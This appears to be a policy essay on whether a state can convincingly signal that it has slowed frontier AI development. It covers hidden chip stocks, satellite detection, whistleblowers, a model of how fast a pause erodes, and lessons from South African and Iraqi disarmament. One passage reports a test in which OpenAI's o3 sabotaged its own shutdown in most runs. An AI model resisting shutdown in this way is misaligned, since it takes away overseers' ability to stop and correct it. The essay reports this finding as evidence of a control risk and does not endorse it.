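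Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, other countries would have reason to attack before it was finished. Its developers might lose control of a system stronger than any army, and anyone who did control it could overpower their own country's institutions. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and should race only if it expects the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, as distinct from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

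A signal can affect the rival's choice only if the rival prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Suppose the rival values mutual restraint at 3, a race between both states at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If it values racing alone at 4, it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race even when it is certain that the announcing state has stopped.

If the dangers reduce the value of racing alone to 2, the rival is in a trust dilemma. Let p be the probability that the announcing state has really stopped. Holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 1 + p, so the rival should hold back if p exceeds 50 percent. A signal that raised p from 40 to 60 percent would change its decision.

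Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a sudden, decisive advantage. If AI strengthens countries gradually, the danger of a preventive attack is smaller and the case for mutual restraint is weaker. But Dodge and Hochberg also describe a technology that could be hard to control. They warn that AI models are developing "a mind of their own", and cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in seven of 100 runs with that instruction. They then recommend going as fast as possible, but don't explain how the United States would keep control of its own models.

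A state that announces a slowdown can offer better checks to a rival that doubts its word, but checks will not persuade a rival that prefers to race anyway. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-takes-all race. The dialogue that began later that year covers incidents and testing, so it is still unclear how Washington would respond to an offer to slow down.

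## Whether a hidden program could matter before it was found

Even a rival that preferred mutual restraint would have reason to keep racing if it suspected that the announcing state had a large secret stock of chips. None of the four measures can rule out such a stock, because they all deal mainly with declared chips.

A convincing signal would even help a state that had a hidden program, because the better the declared sites look, the longer the hidden program can run without competition. Before trusting any of the four signals, the rival has to estimate what a hidden program could achieve before somebody found it.

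### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose the state hides 10,000 H100s, less than 1 percent of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to China. At 40 percent utilization, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year. Epoch AI has estimated that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. In a year, the hidden site could therefore do roughly six times the computation used to train GPT-4, or a quarter of that used to train Grok 4.

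The site would exceed the cap of 10²⁶ operations in nine and a half months, but it would need four years to repeat Grok 4's training. If training methods did not improve, a site this small could violate the agreement without bringing the state close to the frontier.

However, if better methods keep cutting the compute needed by two-thirds each year, a developer could match Grok 4 two years later with about 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which the hidden site could perform in a little over five months. A real slowdown might make methods improve more slowly, because companies would run fewer large experiments.

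The state could also use the site to run models it already has. At 10 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s could generate about 500,000 tokens a second from a model with a trillion parameters. If each copy wrote 50 tokens a second, 10,000 copies could do AI research at once. Their progress would depend on how good the models are at research.

### Searching for chips and buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish searching for hidden chips from supervising known chips and tracking new ones. They argue that as developers need less compute to build a dangerous model, the search will fail before the other two do.

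Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has also located the facilities housing about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the world total. The other 85 percent may not be hard to find, because Epoch looked only for large sites it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images. A search that included smaller sites, or an intelligence agency with access to private records, would find more.

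The ownership figure is less reassuring than it looks, especially about a closed state, because we can know which company owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. The 15.7 million also exclude China's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count those among the remaining 4.5 million, along with 3.36 million that belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. They expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they give as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three days, but the practical limit is much lower, because a cluster that size would need more than a gigawatt of power and would be very hard to hide.

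Estimates of how many chips China has are too rough to reveal that 10,000 are missing. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates of domestic production differ by enough chips to fill 54 hidden sites of this size, and its range for smuggled chips is more than twice as wide.

Counting chips would get easier once an agreement was in force. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced chips. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, the hidden stock could not grow. The rival would then need to find only the chips that existed when the agreement began.

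Koopmanschap and Barten also think no state can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such plants are too large and complex. But the operators of a known Chinese factory could still understate its output, and foreign suppliers' records would not reveal the difference.

Satellites can find the buildings that house chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and above about 5 to 10 megawatts, cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers become an economical way to remove it. A building of about 2,000 square meters can house 10,000 H100s. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers on such a small building would stand out.

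Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their evidence is one open-source analysis by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program identified every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four buildings are too few to set a precise detection limit, and intelligence agencies may have better images and methods.

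| H100s at the site | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations | What a satellite could see if nobody hid the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 years | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 8 years | A building with chillers like those of a hotel or hospital |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| 100,000 | 29 days | A large data center, drawing about 130 megawatts |

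Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state conceals its sites, a rival could not rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They expect the upper end of that range to be hard to hide, but say they are very uncertain about what concealment can achieve.

Finding a data center also doesn't establish what it is for. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it. Epoch also said that many data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to significant AI compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images alongside other methods to check AI agreements.

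A rival could compare buildings it found with the state's list and ask to inspect any that were not on it. But many would be ordinary data centers without AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out some Chinese ones. If a country had 100 unlisted data centers of that size, a rival limited to 20 inspections a year, the maximum in *Article X*, would need five years to visit them all. It would need other evidence to decide which to inspect first.

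### Evidence that a closed state cannot suppress

In an open country, investigators could combine satellite images with building permits, electricity records and conversations with employees. A closed state controls much of this evidence.

| Source of evidence | Who holds it | Use against a closed state |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chip sales and cloud rentals | Companies and governments abroad | Good for legal trade, much weaker for smuggling |
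| Domestic chip production | The state's own companies | Weak without inspectors in the factories |
| Electricity records | The state's own utilities | Weak unless the state hands them over and outsiders can check them |
| Satellite images | The rival | Good for large sites |
| Spies and intercepted communications | The rival | Possible without permission, but unpredictable |
| Interviews | Employees | Weak if officials are listening |
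| Whistleblowers | Employees | Depends on whether they can talk safely |

Electricity records would be inconclusive on their own, even if the state released them. Unlike an office building, a data center draws nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so a steady 10-megawatt load isn't enough to show that a building contains AI chips. The records would be more useful for choosing among buildings that satellites had already found.

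Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to discover secret AI projects. But in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective either is, because a state can confine a secret project to a small, vetted group that it keeps under surveillance.

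Intelligence agencies have discovered secret weapons programs in closed states, but sometimes very late. In September 2009 Western governments exposed Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow, more than two years before it began enriching uranium. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, a site that satellites had photographed for years. The Soviet Union began greatly expanding its biological weapons program in the early 1970s, but Western governments learned the program's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

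A secret AI program might give the rival less time than these weapons programs did. A uranium enrichment plant usually takes years to build and more time to produce enough for a bomb, whereas a completed site with 100,000 H100s could break the cap in a month. Scher also thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs, because data centers and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Intercepting a site's communications may not help much, since the heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the building.

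Even good intelligence might not convince other governments. Agencies often won't reveal their sources, and American claims about Iraq's weapons turned out to be wrong. The announcing state could dismiss an accusation as another mistake unless inspectors could confirm it.

### Protecting people who talk

An employee who knows about a secret data center needs a safe way to report it. Baker and colleagues warn that the usual tools for private communication online don't protect someone if the state is filming them or has compromised their computer. They suggest that the rival, or another outside body, secure a building near the workplace. The state would regularly send relevant employees there for private conversations. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that a long conversation wouldn't give anyone away.

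During the visit, the employee could use a supervised computer, with its screen hidden from everyone else, to check the state's declarations about their own work. An engineer who had never heard of a hidden site might still notice a declared job that her team never ran. The two governments could agree on the questions in advance to keep the conversations from turning into general spying.

Scher suggests rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial violations 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An employee in a closed state would risk much more than a career, and asylum would help little if the police arrested the family before it could leave.

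The state would also choose which employees to send. Outsiders could compare its list with scientific publications and social media, and ask why the list had so few technicians for a large data center. But the state could leave the staff of a hidden site off the list. The visits would therefore be better at exposing false declarations than at finding a separate secret program, unless people at the declared sites noticed that chips or colleagues had disappeared.

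The chance that a hidden program is exposed depends heavily on how many people know about it. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. These lists leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centers. If each of N people has an independent chance q of exposing a program in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. With 300 people and a chance of 0.5 percent each, this is 78 percent. It falls to 14 percent if only 30 people know, or if 300 know but fear cuts each person's chance to 0.05 percent.

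The true odds could be even lower, because people's chances of talking are not independent. A state that selects people for loyalty and watches them closely makes all of them less likely to talk. Baker and colleagues doubt that rewards and protection would overcome a major effort of this kind.

Scher also suggests that leaders publicly order people to report forbidden AI work, including work ordered by a superior. CIA director James Schlesinger gave a similar order in 1973, telling employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A closed state could easily issue such an order without meaning it. The order would be more credible if the state also changed its secrecy laws to protect anyone who reported a breach to the inspectors.

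### Research that needs only a few chips

A secret project to invent better methods could be much smaller than one to train a frontier model. According to a study Scher cites, developers used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ operations, to come up with roughly half of the innovations in training methods and model design that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A server with eight H100s could do that much computing in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

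But engineers report that many ideas that work in small tests fail in larger ones, and Scher cites research showing that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on the scale of the training run. Researchers who want to advance the frontier therefore eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

A state that had invented a new method on a hidden server would probably want to apply it on its largest clusters, which inspectors would be monitoring. Scher suggests that the inspectors, or an automated system, could review the code of every training run there for unfamiliar methods. This would not catch a state that also had 10,000 hidden chips, because it could test and apply the method without a monitored cluster.

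Skilled people are easier to track than small computing clusters. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI. A rival's intelligence service might notice if many of a country's best-known researchers stopped publishing or changed jobs at the same time.

He also guesses that outlawing the research would leave only 1 to 10 percent of the earlier effort, though he calls this speculative. The guess is more plausible for companies and universities than for a government breaking its own promise. Researchers in a secret state program would be following orders, and refusing might be more dangerous than taking part.

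These human limits would matter less if AI systems could do most of the research. Scher points out that a secret project now needs both experts and compute for most work, but would then need only compute. The 10,000 copies of a model at the hidden site would leave no employment records and could not defect.

### How much time the rival would have

Discovering a secret program helps the rival only if it can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time to respond shrinks during a pause. In the model, two countries stop improving their AI, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly starts again, it advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's methods. That learning slows as the gap closes. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader.

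While both countries comply, they keep installing chips, but the gap between their models stays the same. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that began to cheat after two years of compliance would catch up in 5.7 months.

The response window is the time the rival has to act before the secret program overtakes it. Gan measures the window from the day the cheating begins, so the rival has to both detect the secret work and restart its own program in that time. If w is the window in months and m is the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect a secret program, the chance of detecting the program within the window is 1 − e^(−mw).

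In Gan's main example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1 and an unanswered secret advance at 3.2. A cheat that the rival catches in time ends up in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

3.2e^(−mw) + 1(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which means that m must be at least 0.383/w. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring.

Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the amount by which it prefers mutual restraint to a race, so m can be at most 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months. If restarting takes no time, the window equals the follower's catch-up time:

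| Months into the pause | Response window, months | Monitoring needed, detections per month | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring | Better than racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

In the main example, the agreement can hold through month 18.9 of the planned 36. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost them more than the agreement was worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold through month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start, because it would need a window of 13.8 months. If the leader took two months to restart its program, the agreement could hold only through month 10.9.

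These dates depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan chose the values that governments place on each outcome and the cost of monitoring, and says that some of these choices had no evidence to guide them. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. The model also assumes that every detection is accurate and public. It includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the risk of exposing military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

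The clock may also be too strict because the main example assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. That might be true if the follower could use its lead immediately. But in the same calibration, the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only that milestone mattered, the follower's secret advance would not be decisive.

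But deterrence in the model leaves the rival quite exposed. The least monitoring that makes cheating unattractive has only a 32 percent chance of catching it in time, close to the one-third threshold in the earlier example of an announcing state that might cheat. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, they would have only a 49 percent chance of catching a program that began on the first day. A rival worried about a reckless government might find that risk unacceptable.

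A follower also catches up sooner when the two countries are closer in computing power. If it were six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, too little time for the agreement to start at the original monitoring cost. A rival that judged the announcing state's research capacity from a declaration that left out some chips would therefore think it had longer to respond than it did.

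A small hidden site would be a slower threat than the secret advance in Gan's example, in which the follower restarts its whole research program. With 1 percent of the compute, the follower's own research would run at a tenth of the speed. Gan gives a simpler formula for catch-up time that ignores growth in compute and the help that better AI gives to research:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

Here δ, about 0.106, is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u, about 4.4, is the ratio of that learning to the follower's own research when the leader halts. Under the formula, the whole program catches up in 16 months. With 10 percent of the compute, u rises to 14 and catching up takes 25 months. With 1 percent, u rises to 44 and it takes 36 months.

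Three years would give the rival's spies, satellites and informants many more chances to find the site, though the Soviet biological program stayed largely hidden for much longer. The three-year estimate would be too long if compute at the site grew or AI systems sped up the research, and too short if the hidden researchers had trouble learning the leader's methods or had too few chips to use them.

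Gan's date depends most on how fast compute grows and on the cost of monitoring. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement could hold only through month 10.9. If compute stopped growing, the window would stop shrinking. A closed state that limited chip production and let inspectors verify the limit at its factories would therefore give its rival more time to respond to a secret program, even if some of its existing chips remained hidden.

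## Whether rivals believe costly signals

Officials judging an announced slowdown will already have opinions about the government that announced it, and experiments suggest that observers often interpret the same costly act differently depending on what they already believed. Most signaling models instead assume that every observer sees a signal's cost and interprets it the same way.

### Experiments on foreign observers

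Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments on how Americans interpreted Iran's concessions in the 2015 nuclear agreement. People who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds most, so the concessions left Americans more divided. If Americans reacted the same way to an AI slowdown, a closed state that scrapped a data center would mainly persuade people who already favored cooperation.

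Experience does not seem to remove these differences. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) tested Fearon's two signals on members of Israel's parliament. Both signals made a foreign state seem more resolved, to the politicians and to the public. But the politicians varied a good deal in how credible they found the signals, and this variation followed their general outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience.

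Senders and receivers can also disagree about what a signal means. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) reports an experiment designed to isolate the effect of sunk costs. Senders with high resolve were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts, but receivers did not respond as predicted. Quek has since observed that policymakers who send costly signals rarely justify them by their sunk costs. A government that shreds its chips may therefore find that their price does not impress its rival.

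These experiments, apart from the one on Iran, concern threats. Peaceful gestures seem harder to make convincing. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on Americans, mobilizing a small part of an army was enough to look hostile, but removing even a large part did not look conciliatory. Similar observers might be alarmed by one new Chinese data center but unmoved if China retired half its chips.

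*Can Rising Powers Reassure?* (Powers and Strange, 2023) is more encouraging. In the study, members of the public and staff at American foreign policy think tanks answered questions about a hypothetical rising power that was not a democracy. Some read that its foreign aid and investment followed international norms, and others read that they violated those norms. The country's official statements also varied, independently of its behavior. Good behavior generally reduced the perceived threat more than reassuring words did, but the words helped substantially when the behavior matched them. A closed state should therefore both carry out its slowdown and explain it, even though the explanation is not itself a costly signal.

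### From threats to restraint, and from the public to officials

In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that it is systematically harder for a state to convince a rival that its intentions are peaceful than that it will fight. The power-shift problem is part of the reason. When a state is growing more powerful, its present restraint reveals less about its intentions, but its threats are more believable because it will be more willing to fight later. If China slowed down while it still needed foreign chips, American officials could reasonably wonder what it would do once Huawei could supply enough.

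Signals of restraint also tend to leave an honest sender more vulnerable than signals of resolve do. A state that intends to fight loses little by mobilizing, since it will need the troops anyway, but a state that sincerely gives up its chips is weaker if its rival is hostile. Honest states may therefore avoid the boldest gestures, and a dishonest state can then appear honest by making the same cautious ones.

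The rival may also misjudge why the state acted. Beijing might close data centers because it was short of electricity, or withdraw a chatbot to control what citizens read, and call either one a safety measure. In a bargaining dispute, states gain by revealing which issues matter most to them, because they want concessions on those issues. Yoder argues that a state with hostile aims instead gains by obscuring its motives. It can claim that its cooperative acts were motivated by the issues its rival cares about most, and its uncooperative acts by something minor.

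There is better evidence for generalizing from the public to officials. Joshua Kertzer, a Harvard political scientist who worked on both the Iran and the Knesset studies, compared 162 pairs of experimental results in which political elites and ordinary citizens had received the same treatment. He concluded in 2022 that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Powers and Strange also found similar patterns among think tank staff and the public.

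Governments usually make such decisions in groups, though, and groups may be harder to persuade. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Kertzer et al., 2025) found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when given new information. Three earlier group experiments tested several biases linked to hawkish choices, including the tendency to devalue an offer because an adversary made it. Groups were just as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups were no less biased.

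The group's membership also matters. Kertzer and other colleagues examined 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They found that conflictual decisions were more likely when hawkish advisers dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own views. A state announcing a slowdown may therefore need to persuade the most skeptical participants in a rival's deliberations.

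Survey scenarios also leave out most of what officials know. Kertzer and colleagues found in 2023 that adding detail to a scenario weakened the effect of the factor the experimenters varied. Officials with extensive intelligence on the announcing state would probably react less to any one signal than survey respondents do.

In 2024 Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek published parallel experiments on the Chinese and American publics. Both publics, especially the Chinese, showed signs of security dilemma thinking, in which people see their own country's military moves as defensive but don't realize how they look to the other side. Asking people to take the other country's perspective changed their policy preferences, but often toward escalation. Abbe (2026), who reviews research on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns that using perspective-taking as a remedy carries risks.

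None of these experiments involved AI. They give good reason to expect officials to disagree about a slowdown, but they can't show by how much.

### One inspection, two conclusions

Two observers can both reason well and still disagree. Suppose inspectors look for a secret training run in the announcing state. If the state is cheating, they have a 60 percent chance of finding something suspicious (the detection rate). If it is honest, they have a 10 percent chance (the false-alarm rate). The chance of a clean result is therefore 40 percent if the state is cheating and 90 percent if it is honest.

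By Bayes' rule, an observer should multiply the odds that the state is honest by 90/40, or 2.25. For a trusting observer who was 80 percent confident that the state is honest, the odds rise from 4:1 to 9:1, or 90 percent. For a hawkish observer who began at 20 percent, they rise from 1:4 to 0.56:1, or 36 percent. In the earlier trust dilemma, a rival should hold back if it thinks a real slowdown is more than 50 percent likely. The trusting observer would therefore hold back and the hawk would keep racing, even though both read the same report and accepted the same error rates.

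The hawk may also doubt the detection rate. If she thinks a cheating state would steer inspectors away from the evidence, she might put the rate at 15 percent:

| Observer and assumed detection rate | Belief in honesty before | After a clean result | After a suspicious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, 60% | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| Hawkish, 60% | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| Hawkish, 15% | 20% | 21% | 14% |
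| Hawkish, 90% | 20% | 69% | 3% |

With the same error rates, the trusting observer is still more confident after a suspicious result than the hawk is after a clean one. More inspections could narrow the gap. A second independent clean result at the 60 percent detection rate would raise the hawk's confidence to 56 percent. But if she assumes a 15 percent detection rate, ten clean results would raise it only to 31 percent. The results would also have to be independent, and they wouldn't be if every team missed the same hidden room for the same reason.

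Polarization of the kind Kertzer and colleagues found can occur even between people who follow Bayes' rule. If one observer starts out 5 percent confident in the state's claim and another 60 percent, one clean result at the original rates moves them to 11 and 77 percent. The gap grows from 55 points to 66 because people who are nearly certain change their estimates least. Bias may widen the gap further, but the state can't assume that everyone it fails to persuade is unreasonable.

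### Why people believed South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and was working on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. In early 1990, he ordered the program closed. Engineers took the bombs apart, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 without admitting that the bombs had existed. De Klerk told parliament about them only in March 1993.

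IAEA inspectors hadn't watched South Africa dismantle its nuclear weapons, and the government had destroyed the design documents. Some American officials already suspected it of hiding weapons-grade uranium. But South Africa had kept the operating records of its enrichment plant, and the inspectors used them to calculate how much enriched uranium the plant could have produced. Early calculations didn't balance, so the inspectors and the South African staff went back through years of daily records. The agency eventually judged the declared amount consistent with what the plant could have made.

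South Africa also gave inspectors a standing invitation to visit any place at any time, within reason, which was more than its safeguards agreement required. After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA added weapons experts to its team, visited the former weapons buildings and interviewed people who had worked there. It also watched South Africa make its test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. In September 1993 the IAEA reported no sign that South Africa's account was incomplete. Most governments accepted that South Africa had disarmed, even though it kept the uranium, under IAEA inspection.

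Political changes made South Africa's account of giving up its nuclear weapons plausible. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk was negotiating an end to white minority rule and to the country's isolation, so observers could see why the government no longer wanted the bombs. The African National Congress, which expected to win power, also opposed nuclear weapons, so there was less reason to fear a reversal.

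South Africa is an imperfect model for a closed state. It denied most of its people the vote, but it had some independent newspapers and judges. Inspectors there also had uranium to account for, and the finished bombs held a known amount of it. A secret AI laboratory would leave nothing as easy to measure as a bomb's worth of missing uranium.

### Why they did not believe Iraq

In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons and part of its chemical arsenal without keeping a full record. UN inspectors supervised the destruction of a larger share of the chemical weapons, mostly from 1992 to 1994, but Iraq spent years misleading them. It denied having had an offensive biological weapons program until 1995, by which time inspectors had worked out much of the truth. That August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials then led inspectors to a farm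 that held hundreds of thousands of pages of weapons documents, and blamed Kamel for hiding them.

Because Iraq had made false declarations before, an honest one looked much like another false one. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned only in November 2002. By the following March, UN teams had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but they did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began destroying them. On March 7, 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program.

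Iraq gave the UN inspectors who arrived in late 2002 far better access than it had given earlier ones. Hans Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that his teams had reached every site they wanted to see, but that Iraq had not genuinely accepted disarmament and had left important questions unanswered. Iraq couldn't produce complete records of the weapons it had destroyed twelve years earlier.

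Clean inspection results did little to persuade officials in Washington, who already believed Iraq was hiding weapons. American intelligence had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 war, and analysts did not want to repeat the mistake. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney argued that the return of inspectors would give only false comfort. A presidential commission on the intelligence failure reported in 2005 that analysts had accepted information that fitted their theory and rejected information that contradicted it. Some had treated the lack of evidence as proof of how well Iraq concealed its weapons, which amounted to assuming that inspections were very unlikely to detect them.

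Iraq also still had the leader who had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and he had shown no change of purpose that would explain giving them up. Saddam had reason to leave some doubt about whether he still had them, because he wanted Iran to fear him. He also had little assurance that full cooperation would save him, because removing him had been official American policy since 1998. Yoder points out that a threat works only if the target believes it can avoid punishment by complying. Otherwise, the target may do better to withhold concessions.

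Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, and some American officials might have favored war even if they had believed Iraq. But Iraq's case shows that free access may not be enough to convince rivals when a state has a record of deception, especially if it has destroyed the evidence that would support its account.

### What the announcing state could do

A state can try to convince a skeptical rival that an inspection would be likely to catch a violation, even though it can't choose the rival's opinion of it. After a clean inspection, the hawk in the table puts the chance that the state has slowed at 21 percent if she thinks the detection rate is 15 percent, and at 69 percent if she thinks it is 90 percent.

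A closed state could start by letting its rival choose which data centers to inspect. If a state with 200 data centers selects the 20 that foreigners may visit, a skeptic will assume that any forbidden training run is at one of the other 180. If the rival picks 20 at random and only one site hosts a forbidden run, it has a 10 percent chance of picking that site. It would need 120 visits to raise that to 60 percent, unless intelligence helped it choose. The state could help the rival choose by providing electricity and chip records for all 200 sites beforehand. Finding any sites missing from those records would still require a separate search.

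The rival could also choose the tests, for example by picking which interval of a training run to repeat or which servers to open. It would help if the two governments agreed beforehand on what counts as a pass and what the state could do to explain a failure. Blix's staff drew up a document of this kind for Iraq, with steps that could settle each open question, but it is dated March 6, 2003, which was far too late to be useful.

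Honest states need such a procedure because the chance of a false alarm grows with each inspection. If the false-alarm rate is 10 percent, ten independent inspections of a site where nothing is wrong have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one suspicious result. South Africa could explain its early discrepancy because it still had the plant's records. A state that plans to destroy chips should therefore invite inspectors before it starts, and keep the job logs, purchase records and serial numbers afterward.

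A closed state could let the rival's skeptics nominate some of the inspectors, which might persuade officials who would dismiss a report from anyone else. A hawkish legislator would probably take a clean report more seriously if it came from someone she had picked. Beijing would have reason to suspect that some nominees were spies. It could ask for the right to reject a few of them, but a skeptic would take each rejection as a sign that the best inspectors had been kept out.

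Each of these choices also exposes more secrets, so the state might limit the number of visits or exclude some military rooms. It should make these limits public from the beginning, because a rival that learns of an exclusion only when its inspectors are turned away is likely to assume the worst about what the room contains.

According to Yoder, reassurance works only on a rival that thinks the two countries' aims might be compatible. Some officials will be certain that they are not, and will read a clean inspection as successful concealment, no matter who chose the site. The announcing state has a better chance of persuading officials who are suspicious but unsure. Before it gives anything up, it could ask them what evidence would change their minds.

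## What each signal costs an honest state and a cheating one

Officials who doubt the announcing state would do best to ask for the signal a cheating state would find hardest to send. A signal separates honest states from cheating ones only if it costs a cheating state more than an honest one and the difference exceeds G, the extra gain from racing in secret.

The table compares the four signals. Entries marked E are based on a past case, a test or a measurement. Those marked J are judgments, including estimates that depend on assumed prices. No closed state has yet tried these signals to prove it has slowed frontier AI, so most of the E entries are analogies from nuclear and chemical disarmament.

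| Signal | Main cost to an honest state | Extra cost to a cheat | Reversibility | Time to put in place | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign inspectors | Military and commercial secrets (E) | Risk of exposure at every site they can enter (J) | The state can expel them in days but cannot recover its secrets (E) | Months for chip counts, longer for access to whole laboratories (J) | That no unlisted site exists (E) |
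| Removing chips | About $16 billion in the first year for half of China's declared stock (J) | Little, if it has hidden chips (J) | Days for sealed chips, 6 to 19 months to replace destroyed ones (J) | Three to nine months, going by Libya and Syria (E) | That the state declared all its chips (E) |
| Monitoring devices | Up to $34 billion if chips need replacing, and a risk of sabotage (J) | Risk of exposure at the chips they cover (J) | Days for sensors, much longer for built-in licenses (J) | Soon for power meters, years for a complete system (J) | What uncovered chips are doing (J) |
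| Compute reports | Staff time, and a list of possible targets (J) | Almost nothing until someone checks (E) | The state can stop reporting at once (E) | A few months (J) | That the report is complete (E) |

### Which costs a cheat would mind

Removing chips can hurt an honest state more than a cheating one. Suppose two states each declare 1.12 million H100-equivalents, and one of them hides another 100,000. If both retire half of what they declared, they lose the same amount of money, but the honest state loses 50 percent of its computing capacity and the cheating state loses 46 percent. If both cut their declared stock to 8,000, at which point a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take a year, the cheating state still has 108,000 chips, more than 13 times as many as the honest one. It is therefore dangerous for a rival to agree to deep cuts before it has searched for hidden chips.

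Removal does hurt a cheating state that had planned to race on its declared chips, because it reduces G. But the rival can't tell how far G has fallen unless it can estimate the most chips the state could be hiding.

Yoder points out that a credible signal has to be costly for a dishonest sender, but not necessarily for an honest one. Admitting inspectors comes closer to meeting that description than removing chips does. In the earlier example, a cheating state that is caught in time ends up 45 worse off than one that escapes, so each ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of being caught in time adds 4.5 to the expected cost of cheating.

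Inspectors could wrongly accuse an honest state of a breach. If a false accusation took away the benefit of being believed (10) and brought the penalty (20), a 10 percent chance of one would lower the state's expected payoff by 3. The inspectors would then need a 40 percent chance of catching a cheat, up from 33 percent, to make honesty the better choice.

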